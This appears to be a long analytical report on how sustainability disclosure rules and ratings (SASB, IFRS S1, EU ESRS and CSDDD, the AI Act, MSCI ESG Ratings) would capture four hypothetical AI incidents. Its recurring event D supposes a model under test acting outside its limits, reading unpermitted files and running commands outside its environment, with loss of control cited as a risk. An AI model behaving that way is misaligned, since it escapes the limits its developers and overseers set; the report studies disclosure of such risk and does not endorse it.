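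The staff had considered two alternatives. One was to review a few subjects, possibly including AI, across all 77 industries. They judged this slower and riskier because the board would need detailed comments from many industries at once. Their reasons are sensible, but the review won't reach the standards for other sectors that use AI, including banks that use models to refuse loans and retailers that use them to choose staff. The staff hope that what the board learns about AI will inform later updates to those standards.

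It is too early to say which AI risks the new draft will cover. The staff paper names privacy, cybersecurity and effects on workers, but does not discuss misuse or loss of control. AI is not yet part of the board's next work plan because that plan does not exist yet. The board intended to request views in 2027 for a plan starting in 2028. Investors who want a metric for dangerous model behaviour can argue for one in that consultation or, sooner, when the technology draft appears.

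On 29 October 2026 the board discussed the legal standing of the SASB standards. According to the IFRS Foundation, it tentatively decided to explain in the standards that the requirements of IFRS S1 apply when a company uses the SASB standards for its IFRS disclosures. Such companies could also rely on the exemptions in IFRS S1 and use reasonable and supportable information available "without undue cost or effort". The board also discussed whether to rename the standards but made no decision. None of this concerned AI directly, although the exemptions matter for event D.

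### The four events in the metrics

| Event | Closest metric in the software standard | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| A: leaked conversations | TC-SI-230a.1, data breaches | One breach, involving personal data, with 2 million users affected |
| B: discriminatory hiring | None | Nothing specific |
| C: attack using the model | None, unless the service goes down | Nothing about the 200 victims |
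| D: model acting outside its limits | Possibly TC-SI-230a.1 or 230a.2 | Perhaps a breach, if the model threatened the company's own systems or data |

Event A fits the software standard very well. An analyst can compare the 2 million figure with those of other software companies, and the company reports any later losses from privacy cases under TC-SI-220a.3. But the figure doesn't measure how sensitive the data were, so 2 million leaked conversations about illness and divorce count the same as 2 million leaked email addresses.

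The software standard has diversity metrics, but they cover only the developer's own employees, so they would not capture Event B. A company with a diverse staff can still sell a model that rejects older applicants. The standard for general and specialty retailers has a metric for losses from employment discrimination cases, so a retailer that used the model and lost in court could report the loss there. The developer could use that metric in a custom template, but it has little reason to do so.

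In event C, any breach metric would apply to the organisation whose systems the attackers broke into. If the attack was physical, no metric in the software standard applies to anyone. The developer would report the same figures whether there were 200 victims or 200,000.

Whether the company would report Event D depends on how broadly it reads "data breach". The current protocol covers unauthorised occurrences on a company's information systems that endanger the systems or the information in them, and it doesn't require a human intruder. If the model read files it had no permission to open, a cautious company could report a breach with no users affected. If the model only ran commands outside its test environment, the company could reasonably conclude that there was no breach. Even if the company reported the event, an analyst would see one more breach in a total and could not tell that the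 company's own product had caused it. No metric covers the researchers' warning.

### Whether IFRS S1 already covers AI risk

A defender of the present standards could answer that they don't need a separate AI metric. The IFRS Foundation describes IFRS S1 as applying to all sustainability-related risks without specifying them. On this view, a company with a serious AI problem must disclose it anyway, and a list of approved AI topics would soon be out of date.

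The text of IFRS S1 supports this answer. When a company judges whether information about an uncertain event is material, it must consider the range of possible outcomes and their likelihood. It must also consider whether unlikely, high-impact outcomes are material, alone or in combination. The developer therefore can't dismiss event D simply because disaster is unlikely. The exemption for commercially sensitive information covers only opportunities, so an embarrassing test result doesn't qualify, though a law that forbids publication would be a valid reason to withhold it. The revised EU standards give companies more room to withhold information. The developer also can't claim that the results would cost too much to obtain, since they are already in its logs.

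Event C would probably also lead to disclosure under IFRS S1, because the 200 injured people can sue, customers may leave and governments may restrict the product. With 200,000 victims, the likely losses would be far larger and the company would have more to disclose. Event B belongs in the report if the developer expects lawsuits or lost sales. All four events can therefore fall within IFRS S1, including the two with no metric of their own.

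But the company itself decides whether a misbehaving model is a sustainability risk or an ordinary engineering problem, whether the risk could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects, over what period, and whether investors would care. Two developers could have identical results from event D and report them differently. One might expect to fix the model before release and, in good faith, report nothing, while the other fears a six-month delay and spends a page on the problem. An analyst who compares the two reports will probably conclude that the company that reported nothing is safer.

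A metric makes it easier to notice when a company hasn't disclosed something. IAC reported only "Information unavailable," but investors could at least see that the company had no figure to give them. Under the general duty, a developer with no problem can publish the same report as one that has decided its problem is immaterial.

The duty also doesn't apply to many of the largest companies, because the US has not adopted IFRS S1. According to the ISSB's staff, 16 of the 20 companies that make up 74% of the technology sector's value in the S&P Global 1200 are American. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, which is why so many of them now mention AI, but the companies choose the wording.

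The lack of an AI metric is also hard to defend in principle, because other SASB standards already cover disasters that have not happened. Oil and gas producers describe their management systems for identifying and mitigating "catastrophic and tail-end risks" under metric EM-EP-540a.2. Electric utilities report the results of independent safety reviews of their nuclear plants. Several industries, including contract electronics manufacturing in the technology sector, count near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but did not. A company that assembles servers therefore has a metric that covers a shelf falling without hitting anyone, but the developer whose model runs on those servers has no metric that covers event D.

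The ISSB could adapt either approach in its technology draft. A count of AI near misses would need careful design, because a developer that tests its model every day will find more escapes than one that tests once a year, and would look worse. Dividing by the number of tests helps only if the tests are similarly hard. A descriptive metric like the one for oil producers avoids this problem and would be easier to introduce, but even well-written descriptions are difficult to compare, and an analyst would still have to ask each company how often its model escaped.

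## Deciding whether AI risk belongs in an EU sustainability report

Event B has no metric in the SASB software standard, but double materiality makes it more likely to appear in an EU report. Reporting is also compulsory in the EU, although for far fewer companies than lawmakers first intended.

### Which companies have to report

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) originally applied to companies that met two of three criteria: 250 employees, €50 million in net turnover and a balance sheet of €25 million. The Omnibus I Directive, a 2026 simplification law, raised the thresholds. According to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026), an EU company or group is now in scope only if it has both more than €450 million in net turnover and an average of more than 1,000 employees. According to EY's *EU sustainability developments*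 (2026), the change cut the number of companies in scope by more than 80%. The staff threshold matters for AI because a developer can have high turnover with few employees. A developer with €2 billion in turnover and 900 employees would not have to report.

For groups with a parent outside the EU, including the large American AI developers, the duty to report depends on turnover alone. JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* gives the thresholds as more than €450 million in the EU in each of the last two financial years, and more than €200 million at an EU subsidiary or branch. EFRAG's *ESRS-40a Exposure Draft* (2026), a draft standard for such groups, includes entity-specific disclosures, which a company designs itself for matters that no standard covers.

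Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the Omnibus changes into national law. EU companies first report under the new thresholds for financial year 2027, and non-EU parent companies for 2028, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* (2026). The revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) entered into force on 10 November 2026, and Forvis Mazars expects the first mandatory statements under them in 2028 (*Navigating the revised ESRS*, 2026). Readers of these statements may therefore learn of a January 2027 AI incident more than a year after it happens.

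Companies that have had to report since 2024 but now fall below the thresholds can be exempted for 2025 and 2026, according to Regfollower. For 2026, the rest may use the old standards, the old standards with some of the new reliefs, or the revised standards, and must state which they chose. Those that choose the revised standards may also leave out the standards on communities and consumers until financial year 2027, so a 2026 report without a consumer section is not evidence that the company's AI is safe.

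### From the assessment to a standard

The company begins with a double materiality assessment, following the general requirements in EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS 1* (2026). It first identifies the topics on which it has material impacts, risks or opportunities, and then decides what information to publish about each. It must consider impacts beyond its own operations, including those connected with its products, services and business relationships, even where it has no direct contract.

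A company may decide "top-down" whether an impact belongs in its report, based on its business model, sector and locations. It has to assess an impact specifically only where that analysis gives no evident answer. IBR-IRE's *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG Technical* (2026), a comparison published by the Belgian institute of auditors, expects reviewers to check whether companies assessed less obvious topics specifically. Loss of control over AI may well be one of those topics, since it doesn't resemble the usual ones for a software business.

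The company then looks for a topical standard that covers the matter. Five of the ten topical standards are environmental. The others cover the company's own workforce (S1), workers in its value chain (S2), affected communities (S3), consumers and end-users (S4), and business conduct (G1). If none covers a material matter in enough detail, the company must write an entity-specific disclosure.

ESRS 1, including its list of the topics and sub-topics in all ten standards, does not mention AI. Neither do S3 and S4, the standards closest to most of the harms in the example. *Decoding AI Disclosure 2025*, a study of large European companies by FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran, found "nothing specific on AI" in the previous version of the ESRS.

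### How severity and likelihood combine

A company judges harm that has already happened by its severity alone. The ESRS take their definition of severity from the UN Guiding Principles, and any one of its three components can make an impact severe. For potential harm, the company combines severity with likelihood, but if the potential harm is to human rights, severity "takes precedence over its likelihood".

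The standards contain no formula for combining severity and likelihood, and a company may make a purely qualitative judgement. Suppose a company scores each from 1 to 5, multiplies the scores, and treats 10 or more as material. A confusing refund policy that affects many customers might score 2 × 5 = 10 and go into the report. A model escape that could kill people might score 5 × 1 = 5 and be left out. The human rights exception exists to prevent that omission. The escape threatens the right to life, so its low likelihood score should not cancel its severity score.

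ESRS 1 doesn't explain what "precedence" means, so it is less clear how far the exception goes. It is more sensible to make the exception depend on evidence than to ignore likelihood entirely, which would require an accountancy firm to report every far-fetched way its work might lead to a death. Companies use reasonable and supportable information that they can obtain without undue cost or effort, so they can ignore a harm for which no such information exists. Once they have real evidence of a possible deadly harm, they should not exclude it just because the probability is small or hard to estimate. Event D passes on this reading if the researchers' warning is well founded, since the company has both its own test results and expert advice.

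The company may take existing safeguards into account only if it can reasonably assume that they reduce the severity or likelihood of harm. A plan to add safeguards next year doesn't count. In event D, a developer that has already cut the model's access to the web can rate the danger lower, provided it has good reason to think the restriction works. The leak in event A has already caused harm, so paying the victims during the same year does not reduce its severity in that year's assessment.

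The financial test combines the likelihood of a risk with the size of its effect on the company, with no exception for the most serious harms. A company must consider the range of possible outcomes and how likely each is, but ESRS 1 has no equivalent of the sentence in IFRS S1 on unlikely, high-impact outcomes. The impact test therefore matters more for catastrophic risk.

### The four events under both tests

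| Event | Impact test | Financial test | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaked conversations | Material: 2 million people lost their privacy | Material if the company expects large fines or lost customers | S4, privacy |
| B: discriminatory hiring | Material: applicants lost jobs unfairly | Material only if the company expects significant claims or lost sales | S1 for its own applicants; for its customers' applicants, S2 at a stretch, otherwise entity-specific |
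| C: attack using the model | Material: 200 people suffered serious harm | Probably material, because of lawsuits and restrictions | S3 if the victims form an affected community; otherwise entity-specific |
| D: model acting outside its limits | Material if evidence supports the warning | Depends on the expected delay or restrictions | Entity-specific |

Event A clearly belongs under S4, where the developer describes its privacy policies, how customers can complain, its actions and any targets. But EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS S4* (2026) contains no metric for data breaches, so an analyst may get less comparable figures than from a SASB report. ESRS 1 allows companies to draw on the IFRS Foundation's industry guidance when they design their own disclosures, so the developer could add the SASB breach count.

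S4 also requires companies to disclose human rights incidents, but only those that are supported by objective evidence and that a court, the OECD or an administrative authority has formally found to have occurred. A data protection regulator's decision on event A would qualify, but it may come long after the leak. These conditions apply only to incident disclosure, so a company can't cite the lack of a ruling to justify omitting its policies and actions on a material impact.

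The right standard for event B depends on who used the model. If the developer used it to choose its own staff, the harm fits under equal treatment in S1. If the developer sold it to other employers, the rejected applicants are not its employees, and neither S2 nor S4 fits them well. S2 covers equal treatment of workers in the value chain, but the applicants never became workers there. S4 covers discrimination against consumers and end-users, but the applicants did not use the product. The developer must still report the harm if it is material, but it will probably have to do so in an entity-specific disclosure.

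Event C falls under an explicit exclusion in paragraph 7 of S4, which puts misuse or unlawful use of a company's products by consumers and end-users outside the standard's scope. A developer's lawyers could argue that the drafters meant to keep harm from such misuse out of sustainability reports altogether, since the company didn't commit the misuse and can't supervise every customer.

That argument goes too far, because the exclusion applies only to S4. Under ESRS 1, the test is whether an impact is connected with the company through its operations, products or business relationships, regardless of who is at fault. In one of its examples, a lender is connected with the pollution of land and water by a borrower that breached agreed environmental standards. An attack carried out with a developer's model is connected with the developer in much the same way, so the better reading is that a material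 impact excluded from S4 must appear elsewhere in the report.

One possibility is S3, whose sub-topics in EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS S3* (2026) include security-related impacts and communities' civil and political rights. S3 fits reasonably well if the 200 victims live in one town. If they are scattered across several countries, an entity-specific disclosure is more honest than calling them a community. With 200,000 victims, the event would still be "material", because the test has only two results, material or not material. But the disclosure should change, because it must be complete and accurate enough for readers to understand the impact.

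No topical standard covers event D, whose potential victims include people who have never used the product and don't belong to any particular community. G1 concerns business conduct, but its sub-topics are corporate culture, political influence and relations with suppliers. It might apply if the researchers who gave the warning were employees who needed whistleblower protection, or if the company lobbied against safety rules, but neither disclosure would reveal how the model behaved.

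### The AI Act's list

The EU has a separate law that covers events C and D much more directly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks specific to those models that can do large-scale damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Its recitals give examples that include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, failures of control and models that copy themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, has a shorter list of risks that signatories must always assess:

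- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

ESRS 1, S3 and S4 don't refer to the AI Act or to this list. ESRS 1 uses the phrase "systemic risks" only in a passage on the sources of financial risk, which mentions "regulatory changes addressing systemic risks" alongside climate hazards. A developer could use that passage to report that a regulator might delay its model and reduce its revenue, perhaps without telling investors how the model might harm others.

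A report to a regulator is also different from a report to the public. FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran give the example of AI literacy, where the Act requires companies to train their staff but not to publish anything about the training. They place the Act's reporting duties outside traditional ESG reporting. Similarly, a developer can send the authorities a detailed assessment of loss of control that shareholders never see.

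Under ESRS 1, companies should treat information from their own risk management as available without undue cost or effort. A developer that has assessed loss of control for the AI Act therefore can't justify leaving that risk out of its materiality assessment by claiming that the evidence would be too expensive to collect. It can still conclude from the evidence that the risk is not material.

### What the due diligence directive adds

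The ESRS govern what a company reports but do not require it to prevent harm. Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), requires companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment. That requirement is a significant change for a company that ignores voluntary norms such as the UN Guiding Principles.

The Omnibus also reduced its reach. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives the new thresholds for EU companies as 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. For non-EU companies, the general threshold is €1.5 billion in EU turnover, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026). Member states must adopt national rules by 26 July 2028, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

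Even for companies in scope, the directive suits mines and factories better than AI models. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", which includes suppliers and some distributors but not customers' use of the product. A developer would have to consider the workers who label its training data. It could argue that events B and C fell outside the chain because customers or attackers were using the model. Event D is harder to exclude because the developer was testing its own model. The directive also protects the right to life, so the developer would probably have to act on the test results if they showed a serious danger, but not before 2029 under this law.

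### What large European companies disclosed

The *Decoding AI Disclosure* studies of 2024 and 2025 show how much companies already write about AI without a dedicated standard. The researchers searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" in the annual, sustainability and integrated reports of the companies in the STOXX Europe 50, an index of 50 large listed companies. They then counted how many companies disclosed something in each of ten categories.

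| Companies disclosing, out of 50 | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy, risk or opportunity involving AI | 50 | 50 |
| Actual uses of AI | 42 | 45 |
| AI training or industry collaboration | 26 | 38 |
| Board oversight | 23 | 34 |
| Figures on AI (key performance indicators) | 13 | 34 |
| Details of AI risk management | 20 | 32 |
| Mention by the chair or chief executive | 23 | 30 |
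| An AI policy or set of principles | 19 | 28 |
| Senior managers responsible for AI | 24 | 26 |
| Audits of AI systems | 3 | 5 |

The increase in governance disclosure is large for a single year, but audits remain rare, so readers mostly have to trust the companies' own accounts. The rise in figures also offers limited reassurance, because many things can count as a figure on AI. Novartis, for example, linked part of its chief executive's 2024 bonus to what AI tools produced: three molecular leads, one new target for Parkinson's disease and ten improvements to trial designs. These are sensible measures for a drug company, but they don't help readers judge whether an AI system is dangerous.

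The researchers recorded whether a disclosure existed and left assessing its quality for later editions. In the strategy category they gave credit even to vague statements, which partly explains the perfect score. They did not look for disclosures tied to the ESRS or any other specific standard, so we can't tell from the results whether EU reporting rules caused the increase. They also had no separate categories for misuse, loss of control or catastrophe, so a bank that described its checks for biased lending and a developer that described its plans for losing control of a model would each have scored one point for risk management.

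The sample also limits the findings. Most of the 50 companies are banks, insurers, drugmakers, manufacturers and energy or consumer goods companies that use AI, and none mainly sells general-purpose models. Several, including GSK and Nestlé, have parents outside the EU. Daniel Malan, who directs Trinity's corporate governance research group, welcomed the progress but told the Irish Examiner that much work remains to standardise reporting frameworks so that readers can compare companies.

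### Whether entity-specific disclosure is enough

Entity-specific disclosure could in principle make an AI standard unnecessary, even for catastrophic risk. The case for relying on it is stronger than the similar case for IFRS S1. A company must disclose any material matter that the standards don't adequately cover, even if the danger falls entirely on other people. The severity exception favours including deadly risks. The disclosure must cover governance, strategy and management of the risk, with metrics and targets where they are material. An outside assurance provider reviews the sustainability statement. If an honest developer has good evidence of event D, the existing rules are enough to require it to disclose the risk.

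The EU rules are much less effective against a developer that would prefer not to report AI risk. As under IFRS S1, the developer can judge the risk too remote to include, and readers of the report won't see that anything was left out. The assurance provider can question the developer's reasoning, but may have little experience of testing AI models.

EFRAG advised that companies should not be required to publish immaterial information. The European Commission changed this to a ban, which also applies to entity-specific disclosures, to shorten reports full of unimportant detail. As a side effect, a developer unsure about event D can't simply include it as an ordinary disclosure to be safe. It must first decide that the matter is material, or use one of the limited exceptions for supplementary information.

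A developer that finds event D material may still withhold some details. To omit commercially sensitive information, it must show, among other things, that readers would still get a fair and balanced understanding of its material risks and impacts. The exemption for trade secrets does not have that condition. It covers technological information and the results of innovation if they legally qualify as trade secrets, and a developer might argue that tests of an unreleased model do. The developer must make every effort to preserve the disclosure's overall relevance and must state, for each omitted datapoint, that it used the exemption. How useful that notice would be is unclear in an entity-specific disclosure, where the developer chose the datapoints itself.

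The remaining weakness is that these disclosures are hard to compare. Companies must consider how the disclosures they design themselves compare with others in the sector, but two developers can easily choose different measures. If one reported the number of escapes per thousand tests and the other reported the share of models that passed a safety review, an analyst couldn't tell which developer was safer. The CSRD once provided for sector standards that could have set a common measure, but DLA Piper notes that the Omnibus removed them.

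Investors can partly make up for this by asking all developers the same questions. ESRS 1 lets a company add information that isn't material to meet a specific user's data demands, as long as it labels the information clearly. An asset manager could ask each developer how many times its models exceeded their permitted limits, how difficult the tests were and what the company did next. The developer could publish the answers in its sustainability statement or refuse.

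## Reading an MSCI ESG Rating for AI risk

Disclosure standards leave investors to compare companies themselves, whereas MSCI sells a comparison, rating companies on a seven-level scale from AAA (best) to CCC (worst). *Sustainability and Climate Symbols & Definitions* (MSCI, 2026) describes the rating as an opinion of how well a company manages environmental, social and governance issues that may bring it financial losses or benefits. The rating also depends on how the company compares with others in its industry.

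MSCI builds the letter rating from scores on Key Issues. Its full list of 33, reprinted in its March 2026 methodology for executive pay (MSCI, 2026), includes Carbon Emissions, Chemical Safety and Tax Transparency, but not AI. An analyst has to look for AI risk under other Key Issues, above all Privacy & Data Security.

### Which developers have a rating

MSCI rates roughly 9,000 companies and other issuers. It calibrates its scores on the companies in its ACWI index, which covers large and mid-sized listed companies worldwide. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are all in that index, so each should have a letter rating. Anyone can look up company ratings for free through the tools that accompany MSCI's *ESG Industry Materiality Map*.

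A rating applies to a whole company, so Google DeepMind's models count only as part of Alphabet. When MSCI measures a company's exposure to a risk, it usually weights each line of business by its share of sales, assets or operations. If it uses sales, a laboratory that earns 2% of its parent company's sales has a 2% weight in the parent's business exposure, however dangerous its models are.

OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers as private companies, and a private developer may have no letter rating. MSCI offers two substitutes. A private company can request a provisional rating, marked "(p)", which describes the company at one point in time and can draw on unpublished information. MSCI also estimates "indicative" scores from the ratings of similar companies, using only sector, location and revenue. Two private developers with the same revenue in the same country would get the same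 indicative score even if one had stopped testing its models.

### How MSCI builds the letter

MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) describes the steps. That edition expired on 23 March 2026, when version 5.0 of the model went live, according to MSCI's archive of old methodologies. The version 5.0 changes listed in MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) don't alter the basic sequence.

MSCI first chooses two to seven environmental and social Key Issues for each of 163 sub-industries. It looks for activities that do unusually large harm to outsiders or workers. For health and safety, it uses accident statistics. Underground coal mines have 0.45 deaths per 1,000 employees and surface mines have 0.13, so underground mining gets a higher exposure score. MSCI typically proposes adding a Key Issue to a sub-industry if the sub-industry's average exposure is at least 5 out of 10 and at or above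 the 80th percentile of all sub-industries.

MSCI then gives each environmental or social Key Issue a weight, typically 5% to 30% of the rating, depending on how much the industry contributes to the harm and how soon MSCI expects the risk to materialise. A high-impact issue that could materialise within two years counts three times as much as a low-impact issue that is at least five years away.

Governance makes up at least 33% of every company's rating. Each company starts with a governance score of 10 and loses points for weaknesses in its board, pay, ownership, accounting, business ethics and tax transparency. Many deductions are small. For example, a company typically loses 0.2 points if it doesn't link executive pay to any sustainability measure. MSCI does not consider whether the measure is effective, so a developer could avoid this deduction by rewarding its chief executive for cutting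 office emissions, even if it also paid bonuses for releasing models early.

MSCI averages the governance score with the Key Issue scores, using the weights, and rescales the result against the range of scores in the industry:

Final score = 10 × (company's average − industry minimum) ÷ (industry maximum − industry minimum)

The minimum and maximum are benchmark values. A company below the minimum gets 0, and one above the maximum gets 10. MSCI converts the final score into a letter rating by dividing the 0–10 scale into seven equal bands. BBB, for instance, runs from 4.286 to 5.714.

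An internal MSCI committee reviews some rating changes before they take effect. Florian Berg and three other academics argued in a 2026 working paper that the committee overrides the model to bring ratings closer to competitors' and to spare investors the cost of rebalancing. MSCI (2026) rejects this in *What a Recent Working Paper Gets Wrong About MSCI ESG Ratings*, saying that the committee acts only in limited, defined cases, that its analysts cannot see competitors' scores, and that it discloses any adjustments. Clients can also obtain the pre-adjustment scores to check whether the model or the committee produced a particular letter rating.

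MSCI's method for choosing and weighting Key Issues favours harms that have already occurred. When a risk mainly takes the form of incidents, MSCI judges an industry's impact by the severity of its past controversies, and rates it low if they were all minor. A new Key Issue for loss of control would start with a low weight because no developer has yet caused a disaster of that kind. It would get the lowest weight if MSCI also judged the danger to be more than five years away.

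MSCI can depart from the industry's list of Key Issues for a single company, and did so for about 21% of companies in March 2024. Two of the permitted reasons could apply to an AI developer. One is a unique business model. MSCI added Product Safety & Quality for Herbalife, which it classes as a personal products company, because food safety bodies regulate its weight supplements. The other is a severe controversy about an issue outside the industry's list, which is why the food distributor Sysco has a score for Labor Management.

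MSCI could use the first reason to assess a model developer on Product Safety & Quality now, without creating an AI Key Issue. Event C might lead to the same assessment for the second reason, but Event D could not because there is no controversy about it.

### What version 5.0 changed

None of the listed changes in version 5.0 concerns AI. The most relevant one is that the points a company loses for a controversy now depend on how severe the case is, whether it is still open and what role the company played. According to its FAQ, MSCI (2025) made this change to reduce the impact of concluded cases and cases in which the company is only indirectly involved.

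For event C, the number of points the developer lost in its MSCI rating would depend largely on whether MSCI saw it as directly involved in the attack. The developer would argue that the attackers did the harm and that its role was indirect. The UN Guiding Principles make a similar distinction to determine whether a company should provide a remedy.

Version 5.0 also gives each management indicator its own weight and standardises the scoring of performance figures for several Key Issues. Under the new version, a company keeps its old letter until its score is more than 0.1 points past the boundary between letters.

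Before the launch, MSCI (2026) presented simulations in a webinar for clients and rated companies. About 37% of issuers would change letter rating, 26 percentage points because of the new model and 11 because of new data. Large companies' ratings were more stable, as issuers keeping their letter made up about 76% of total market value. If a developer's letter changed in March 2026, an analyst should therefore check whether the company did anything differently.

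Scores can also change between annual reviews. MSCI recalculates them every week, and in an average week it updates 260 companies for new controversies. A significant change in a score may trigger a review of the letter rating.

### What the privacy score measures

The Privacy & Data Security Key Issue covers how much personal data a company collects, the laws it faces, how vulnerable it is to breaches and how it protects data. MSCI (2024) set out the calculation in its methodology. Version 5.0 has superseded that edition, but an illustration from the 2026 webinar still fits the 2024 formula.

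Exposure has three parts. The first is a score for each line of business, which averages the sensitivity of its data with the industry's record of breaches. Activities that involve health data or selling advertising get higher sensitivity scores. The breach record combines the frequency of breaches, relative to sales, with their cost per record. MSCI takes these figures from sources such as IBM and the Ponemon Institute's annual study of breach costs.

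The second part is a company factor, which is 1 if the company collects personal data and 0.5 if it doesn't. The third is a geographic score based on how strict local privacy law is, how likely the law is to change, and local breaches. This score can raise or lower exposure by up to half.

A chatbot developer will probably have high exposure, since its users discuss their health and finances. MSCI bases the business score on the type of activity, so two chatbot developers in the same category would get the same score for that line of business, even if one stored all conversations for years and the other deleted them overnight. Any difference in how they handle data has to appear in the management score.

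| Management indicator | In the March 2024 list | Weight in the 2026 illustration | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of security certifications | Yes | 7.5% | 10 |
| Type of security certification | Yes | None | None |
| Data protection programmes for suppliers and partners | Yes | 7.5% | 5 |
| Consent for secondary uses of data | Yes | 7.5% | 10 |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | No | 7.5% | 10 |
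| Limits on collecting and keeping customer data | Yes | None | None |
| Staff training on privacy and security | Yes | 11.7% | 10 |
| Responsibility for privacy and security | Yes | 11.7% | 10 |
| Frequency of security audits | Yes | 11.7% | 10 |
| Scope of the data protection policy | Yes | 11.7% | 10 |
| Customers' rights over their data | Yes | 11.7% | 10 |
| Measures to address data breaches | Yes | 11.7% | 5 |

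The weighted scores in the illustration, which is for an unnamed US consumer electronics company, add up to 9.0.

No indicator mentions AI, and some that sound relevant are narrower than they seem. Unlike the similar SASB metric, MSCI's indicator on secondary uses covers only whether a company gets consent before renting, selling or giving personal data to third parties. A developer that trains its next model on customers' conversations and keeps the data in-house could still get full marks on it.

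The indicator on limiting data collection is closer to an AI issue. In the 2024 list, MSCI asked whether a company commits to minimising the personal data it handles and avoids collecting such data from third parties. A developer that trains a model on text from across the web would struggle to meet that standard. The indicator has no weight in the 2026 illustration, where the other ten account for the whole score.

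### Working through event A

MSCI combines exposure and management in one formula:

Key Issue score = 7 − (exposure − management)

A company whose management score equals its exposure score gets 7, and one with more exposure needs better management to score the same. MSCI treats any exposure below 2 as 2, so a company with no exposure and no safeguards scores 5 rather than the 7 it would get without that floor.

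Suppose the example company has a business exposure of 8, a company factor of 1 and a geographic score of 6. The geographic multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 1.1, so exposure is 8 × 1 × 1.1 = 8.8. The management score, using figures from MSCI's illustration, is 9.0 for practices minus 1.3 for existing controversies, or 7.7. The Key Issue score is 7 − (8.8 − 7.7) = 5.9.

Event A then raises the controversy deduction to an assumed 3.0. Converting the result to a letter rating requires three more assumptions: privacy has a weight of 20%, the company averaged 5.0 across all issues before the leak, and the industry's range runs from 3 to 7. All the inputs except the management figures are invented. The last column uses the largest deduction in the 2024 methodology, 5 points.

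| | Before the leak | After event A | Largest deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Practices | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Controversy deduction | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Management | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Privacy score | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Average across all issues | 5.00 | 4.66 | 4.26 |
| Final score against peers | 5.00 | 4.15 | 3.15 |
| Letter | BBB | BB | BB |

The leak lowers the company's rating from BBB to BB, but only just. If privacy had a weight of 15%, the final score would be 4.36 and the company would stay at BBB. If the company improved its plan for handling breaches enough to raise that indicator from 5 to 10, its practices score would rise by about 0.6, which is about a third of what it lost through the leak.

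The last column shows that a privacy disaster with the maximum 5-point deduction would leave the company at BB, the same letter as after event A, even if the disaster were much worse. Once a company has lost all 5 points, further victims don't lower its privacy score.

A governance failing can lower a company's average score across all issues more than the leak does. A company that does not disclose its chief executive's pay typically loses 1.2 governance points. If that deduction carries through in full at the minimum 33% weight, it lowers the average by 0.40, compared with 0.34 for the leak of 2 million people's conversations. This makes some sense in a rating for investors, who have good reasons to distrust a company that hides its chief executive's pay, but it would be very strange in a ranking of harm.

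### Whether event D or an end to safety testing would change the score

| Event | Input that could change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A: leaked conversations | Privacy controversy deduction | Lower privacy score, perhaps a lower letter |
| B: discriminatory hiring | Controversy deduction on another Key Issue | Depends on the company's Key Issues and the severity of the case |
| C: attack using the model | Controversy deduction; possibly a new Key Issue for the company | Depends on severity and on the company's role |
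| D: model acting outside its limits | None in the privacy score, unless the event becomes a privacy controversy | Probably none |

Event D does not affect exposure, which depends on the company's lines of business, its markets and whether it collects personal data. The event also doesn't affect the ten privacy practices, because the developer can have certified security, trained staff and frequent audits while its model runs commands outside its permitted environment. A privacy controversy would require a public allegation involving personal data.

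MSCI also bases its ordinary ratings only on public information, so unpublished test results can't affect a company's letter rating. Publishing them could only lower the company's score or leave it unchanged, so the rating gives the developer a small reason not to be open about event D.

A decision to stop safety testing could affect the rating only through MSCI's indicators of product quality. A sample company report in the 2026 webinar lists these indicators, including "Extent of product testing capacity". Others cover safety certification, staff training on quality, responsible marketing, and contingency plans to keep products in stock, reliable and safe. They seem written for makers of physical goods, but an MSCI analyst could reasonably count tests of an AI model as product testing.

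Each of these indicators has a weight of 11% in the sample. If the testing indicator fell from 10 to 0, the practices score would fall by 1.1 points. If these practices made up the whole management score, the Product Safety & Quality score would also fall by 1.1. With a 15% weight for that Key Issue and the same industry range as before, the final score would fall by about 0.4, less than a third of the width of a letter band.

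Even that small effect requires MSCI to assess the developer on Product Safety & Quality, treat model testing as product testing, and find out that the testing has stopped. The last may be the hardest because MSCI does not conduct on-site reviews or visits, according to its *Procedures of Engagement with Rated Items*. A developer could dismiss its safety testers and leave an old description of their work on its website. MSCI might learn of the change from a journalist or a former employee, but otherwise it would have no reason to lower the score.

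### What the letter can tell an investor

MSCI would not regard most of this as a defect. It says the ratings have one purpose, to measure a company's resilience to financially material risks. A pension fund deciding between two software companies may well want to know which is more likely to lose money over a data breach, and the privacy score helps with that. If MSCI also tried to measure danger to the public, the letter rating would mix two things and be less useful for either.

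This is a good answer for harms that cost the company little, but it is less convincing for event D, which could also be expensive for the developer. MSCI's definition of financial relevance includes issues that "may result in" losses. A model that doesn't stay within its limits seems to meet that definition at least as well as a weak data protection programme for suppliers, for which MSCI has a separate indicator. So besides excluding harm to others by design, the rating leaves out part of the AI risk that it is meant to measure.

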